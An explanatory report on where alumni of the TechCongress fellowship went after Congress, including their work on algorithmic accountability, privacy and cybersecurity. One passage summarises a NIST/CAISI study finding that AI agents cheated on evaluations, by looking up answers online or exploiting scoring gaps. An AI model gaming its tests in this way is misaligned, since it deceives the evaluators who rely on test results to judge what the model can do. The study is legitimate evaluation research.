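After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration replaced technology officials and cut several of the organisations where these fellows had worked. At the FTC, Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced Stephanie Nguyen as chief technology officer, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). Neither had been a TechCongress fellow, but the change shows how vulnerable such jobs are to a change of administration. Soghoian's job depends instead on one senator, and he has kept it under presidents of both parties.

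GSA closed 18F, where Mill first worked in government, at the start of March 2025. The zero trust strategy was less vulnerable because its main deadline had passed four months before the inauguration, and agencies had already bought and installed much of what it required. CISA lost about a third of its staff over the year. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led Secure by Design, both left in April 2025, before the first companies to sign its pledge had reached the end of their year. The pledge had no legal force, so it depended heavily on officials continuing to ask companies what they had done.

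The workforce strategy suffered most directly in federal hiring, the area where the government had the most control. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring on his first day in office, and changing how agencies choose applicants does little good while they can hire very few people.

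## Fellows who went to think tanks, advocacy groups and technology companies

Congress has few permanent posts for technologists, and federal agencies have been cutting theirs, so former fellows who want to keep working on technology policy may have to do so elsewhere. Alumni have gone to the ACLU, the Atlantic Council, Mozilla and Google, among others. Many still work on problems they first encountered in Congress, most of which Congress has not solved.

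### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

B Cavello worked on the problem of software that makes unfair decisions about people as a 2021 fellow in Wyden's office, and returned in January 2026 to teach the new class about it, according to TechCongress (2026). TechCongress' *B Cavello* describes earlier work at IBM's AI division and at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, where Cavello studied how AI affects jobs and the economy.

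Wyden's bill on the subject, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, covers software that helps companies make important decisions, such as whom to hire, whom to accept as a tenant and what to charge for a loan. He introduced a new version in 2022, soon after Cavello's fellowship, and others in 2023 and 2025. In a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2023), Senator Cory Booker gave the example of hospital software that understates the health needs of Black patients.

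Under the 2025 version, a company with more than $50 million in revenue would have to test such software for accuracy, bias and privacy risks. It would report the results to the FTC before and after it started using the software, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2164*. The bill also covers companies that hold data on very large numbers of people. PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* says each company would have to record where its data came from, how it ran the tests, whether the software worked worse for some groups, and what the company did about that.

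The FTC would need more staff and new powers to carry out its role. Tech Policy Press reported that the 2022 version would have created a Bureau of Technology at the agency, led by a chief technologist, and let the FTC treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The 2023 version allowed for up to 75 new staff and a public database where consumers could look up how companies use automated decisions, according to Courthouse News.

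Seventy-five people could not closely check every large company's software, and the companies would be testing their own products. The database might therefore do more good than the reports, because a rejected tenant or a journalist could compare what a landlord had disclosed with what happened. That would work only if the published entries were detailed, and companies would have good reasons to keep them vague.

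Five years after Cavello's fellowship, the 2025 bill has not become law and is useful mainly as a case study for new fellows. It had seven co-sponsors and was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Wyden will have to introduce it again.

### Testing algorithms from outside

Researchers can test some software without such a law if they can get the data. Marissa Gerchick does this work for the ACLU. At Stanford's Computational Policy Lab, she had analysed algorithms that governments use, and she then spent her fellowship with the Democratic staff of the Senate antitrust subcommittee. ACLU's *Marissa Gerchick* gives her current title as data science manager and algorithmic justice specialist. Her technical work supports the ACLU's lawsuits and campaigns.

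Gerchick, Shemtov and Xu studied software that officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. If the software scores a report too high, officials may investigate a family that has done nothing wrong, and if it scores one too low, they may leave a child in danger. Wyden's bill applies to companies, so it would not have required the county to test this software. An outside study can fill some of that gap, but the county can ignore it.

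Crystal Grant, a geneticist, also went from Congress to the ACLU. As a 2020 fellow in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, she worked on three bills, none of which was introduced. Her investigations of federal agencies had more effect. In her account for TechCongress, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention corrected a miscalculated risk of death from COVID-19 for people of colour after she looked into its statistical methods, and her research on racial bias in medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act. Others may have been pressing the agencies on the same points, but a scientist is better able than most congressional aides to find a mistake in a mortality estimate.

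Grant was then a technology fellow at the ACLU, according to the ACLU's *Crystal Grant*. An undated Progressive Policy Institute biography, *Crystal Grant*, lists her next job as senior technology adviser at the FTC. By 2025 she was a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, working on AI's implications for biological threats.

The FTC hired a former fellow after she had worked at an advocacy group. Another former fellow, Anna Lenhart, left Congress for academia and later became a senior adviser at OSTP, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anna Lenhart*. Such indirect moves from Congress to an agency are easy to miss.

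### Maia Hamin

Maia Hamin also returned to government after working at a think tank. She had been a software engineer at Palantir, the data analysis company, where she built privacy and security protections for clients. After her 2022 fellowship with Wyden, she joined the Atlantic Council. DFRLab's *Maia Hamin* lists her as an associate director of the council's cybersecurity programme, with reports from early 2024.

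The first of these, in January 2024, was about software liability, the idea that a company should be legally responsible when it sells insecure software. CISA's Secure by Design pledge was voluntary, whereas liability could make companies pay for their mistakes. The Biden administration had revived the idea in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. Hamin and her co-authors identified the questions that such a law would have to settle, such as how secure software must be before its maker is safe from a lawsuit. They also traced how people had argued about these questions over several decades. Hamin had recently been a congressional aide, and such a list is most useful to the aides who write bills.

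A month later, she and Stewart Scott published a report on whether generative AI can help hackers. They considered different stages of attack and types of attacker separately, which is sensible because a tool that helps a beginner write a convincing phishing email may be of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

By late 2025 Hamin was working on a related problem at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests what AI models can do by giving them tools and a task, such as finding a security flaw in a practice system. A model may pass without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records of past tests for such cases, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published the results online at the end of November as *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (NIST, 2025).

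Some models had found the answers on the internet, and others had exploited gaps in the scoring. At least 4.8 per cent of attempts on one of CAISI's own hacking tests succeeded by cheating, compared with well under 1 per cent on two public benchmarks. Even these small shares could change which of two similar models looks more capable. Hamin and Edelman advise other testers to read the records of what models did, close loopholes in the tasks and tell models clearly what they may not do.

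Hamin's liability report could affect policy only if someone in government acted on it. Her work on cheating is more directly useful because her own agency runs the tests.

### Alumni of Republican offices

Lacey Strahm worked on national data privacy for the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee during her 2022 fellowship. The committee drafted a broad privacy bill that year, but it did not become law. TechCongress' *Lacey Strahm* says she had already worked on open government data at Schmidt Futures, which Victoria Houed joined after her own fellowship. Strahm also helped lead a Schmidt Futures programme that aimed to bring 10,000 technologists into government.

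She now works on policy at OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy-enhancing technologies. These are meant to make some uses of personal data safe by letting people learn from the data without seeing all of it. For example, a researcher might query a hospital's computers and get back an average without seeing any patient's records.

OpenMined's page *Lacey Strahm* lists 26 articles. One discusses how federal agencies could share more data with each other, as Trump directed in a March 2025 executive order, without sacrificing privacy. That question is close to her work at Schmidt Futures, and it matters because linking government databases makes it easier both to catch fraud and to watch people. Another article covers Congress's interest in privacy-enhancing technologies, as shown in the final report of its AI task force.

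OpenMined would benefit if Congress and the agencies adopted such tools. It is already a partner in the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power and data. It also sent a written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forums, meetings where senators heard from outside experts. Strahm's work has introduced officials to a technical option, but there is no sign yet that it has changed a rule.

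Lars Erik Schönander worked for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, before his 2024 fellowship and returned there afterwards. He told TechCongress that he had felt strange giving Congress recommendations without knowing how it made policy. As a fellow, he worked for Senator Joni Ernst on the Senate Small Business Committee, mostly on a federal programme that funds research at small companies. He used public records to find companies in the programme with risky foreign ties. At a hearing, Ernst named one whose chief executive sat on the boards of investment companies linked to a Chinese state-owned bank.

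Schönander says the fellowship made him "a more effective advocate". He returned to the think tank as a research fellow and planned to start an MBA to prepare for a career in manufacturing. His example is good evidence that a year in Congress improves the advice former fellows give from outside. It also shows that Congress may get little time from someone it has trained.

Maurice Turner was a 2017 fellow with the Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He led work on election security at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then returned to government to advise the executive director of the US Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. After that he was a cybersecurity fellow at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, according to GMF's *Maurice Turner*.

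### Technology companies and AI laboratories

Joel Burke took a policy job at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after working for two Republicans in Congress. He had previously worked at an AI start-up and led a team in Estonia's e-Residency programme, which lets foreigners use the country's online services. As a 2022 fellow he worked for Representative August Pfluger of Texas. He later worked for Senator Mike Rounds, where he helped with the AI Insight Forums and drafted amendments to the annual defence bill, some of which became law. By 2024 he was advising Mozilla on AI, privacy and national security.

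Ellie Sakhaee, a 2021 fellow with a doctorate in computer science, went to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and then to Google. An undated conference biography, RoboBusiness' *Ellie Sakhaee*, describes her as a manager of AI and emerging technology policy who leads research on AI agents, robotics and the use of AI in science. It lists her as a speaker in a policy discussion on 21 October 2026 about using robots to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

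Neither title makes its holder a lobbyist, but a company's policy research can supply the arguments its lobbyists use. The distinction between these jobs and lobbying therefore matters less than it would for an engineering job.

There is no sign of any former fellow at Anthropic or OpenAI. Some, particularly technical ones, may have taken jobs there without publicity, but the absence is still a little surprising because AI companies want people who understand Washington. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that it was tripling its policy team and opening a permanent office in the city, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

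Anthropic's choice of lobbyists suggests that AI laboratories already employ plenty of technologists but lack people with long experience of Congress and many contacts there. A fellow with one year on the Hill has less of both. Legis1 counted $4.94 million of spending on lobbying for Anthropic since March 2023, about a fifth of it through outside firms. One of those firms assigned the company a former policy director for Representative Elise Stefanik and a former aide to the Senate health committee, neither of whom appears on TechCongress's class lists.

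### Does the knowledge leave public service?

The case for these moves is that former fellows bring an understanding of government to organisations that need it. Congress hears from such organisations every day and benefits if their advice is practical. Burke similarly told TechCongress that lobbyists who used to be congressional staff are among the best-informed people on how legislation works.

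That is probably true, but it also supports the opposing argument. An aide who relies on a former colleague for advice on procedure may not notice when the advice suits the colleague's employer. Fellows told Shorr in 2018 that they could tell when a visiting lobbyist's technical claims were wrong. When such a fellow leaves for a technology company, the office loses that check on lobbyists, and the company has hired someone who knows which claims an office without a technologist would accept.

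The careers support the first view more for think tanks and advocacy groups than for companies. Hamin, Grant, Turner and Lenhart all took government jobs after working outside government, and brought back what they had learned in both places. Burke and Sakhaee have not returned. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion. Companies also usually pay much more than agencies, which makes it harder to go back. Alumni who stayed in policy are also more likely to have public biographies than those who returned to writing software.

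Advocacy groups have interests too. The ACLU wants evidence for its lawsuits, and OpenMined wants governments to use the kind of technology it develops. However, outsiders can read and dispute what these groups publish, which is much harder to do with advice that a company's policy team gives in private.

Cavello, Strahm, Turner and Lenhart all helped train the class of 2026. Julie Lin, a former Microsoft hardware engineer who was a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, is now an independent consultant. She is building a tool with another alumnus to map the companies and other influences behind a bill, because even people inside Congress often could not tell why a bill had started to advance. The tool is meant to help the public see who is lobbying for what and to help advocates lobby better.

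In a testimonial for TechCongress, James Gimbi, who served with Senator Rand Paul in 2018, calls the fellowship "a huge differentiator in competitive interviews." This advantage helps fellows as much when they apply for jobs at Google as when they apply to the FTC.

TechCongress has been inconsistent about which of these jobs count as success. It has claimed that over two-thirds of alumni stay in the public sector, but in 2025 it wrote that two-thirds work in "the public sector and social impact spaces". The 2025 description would include Gerchick and Strahm. It might include Burke, since a nonprofit foundation owns Mozilla, and could even include Sakhaee if responsible AI counts as social impact.
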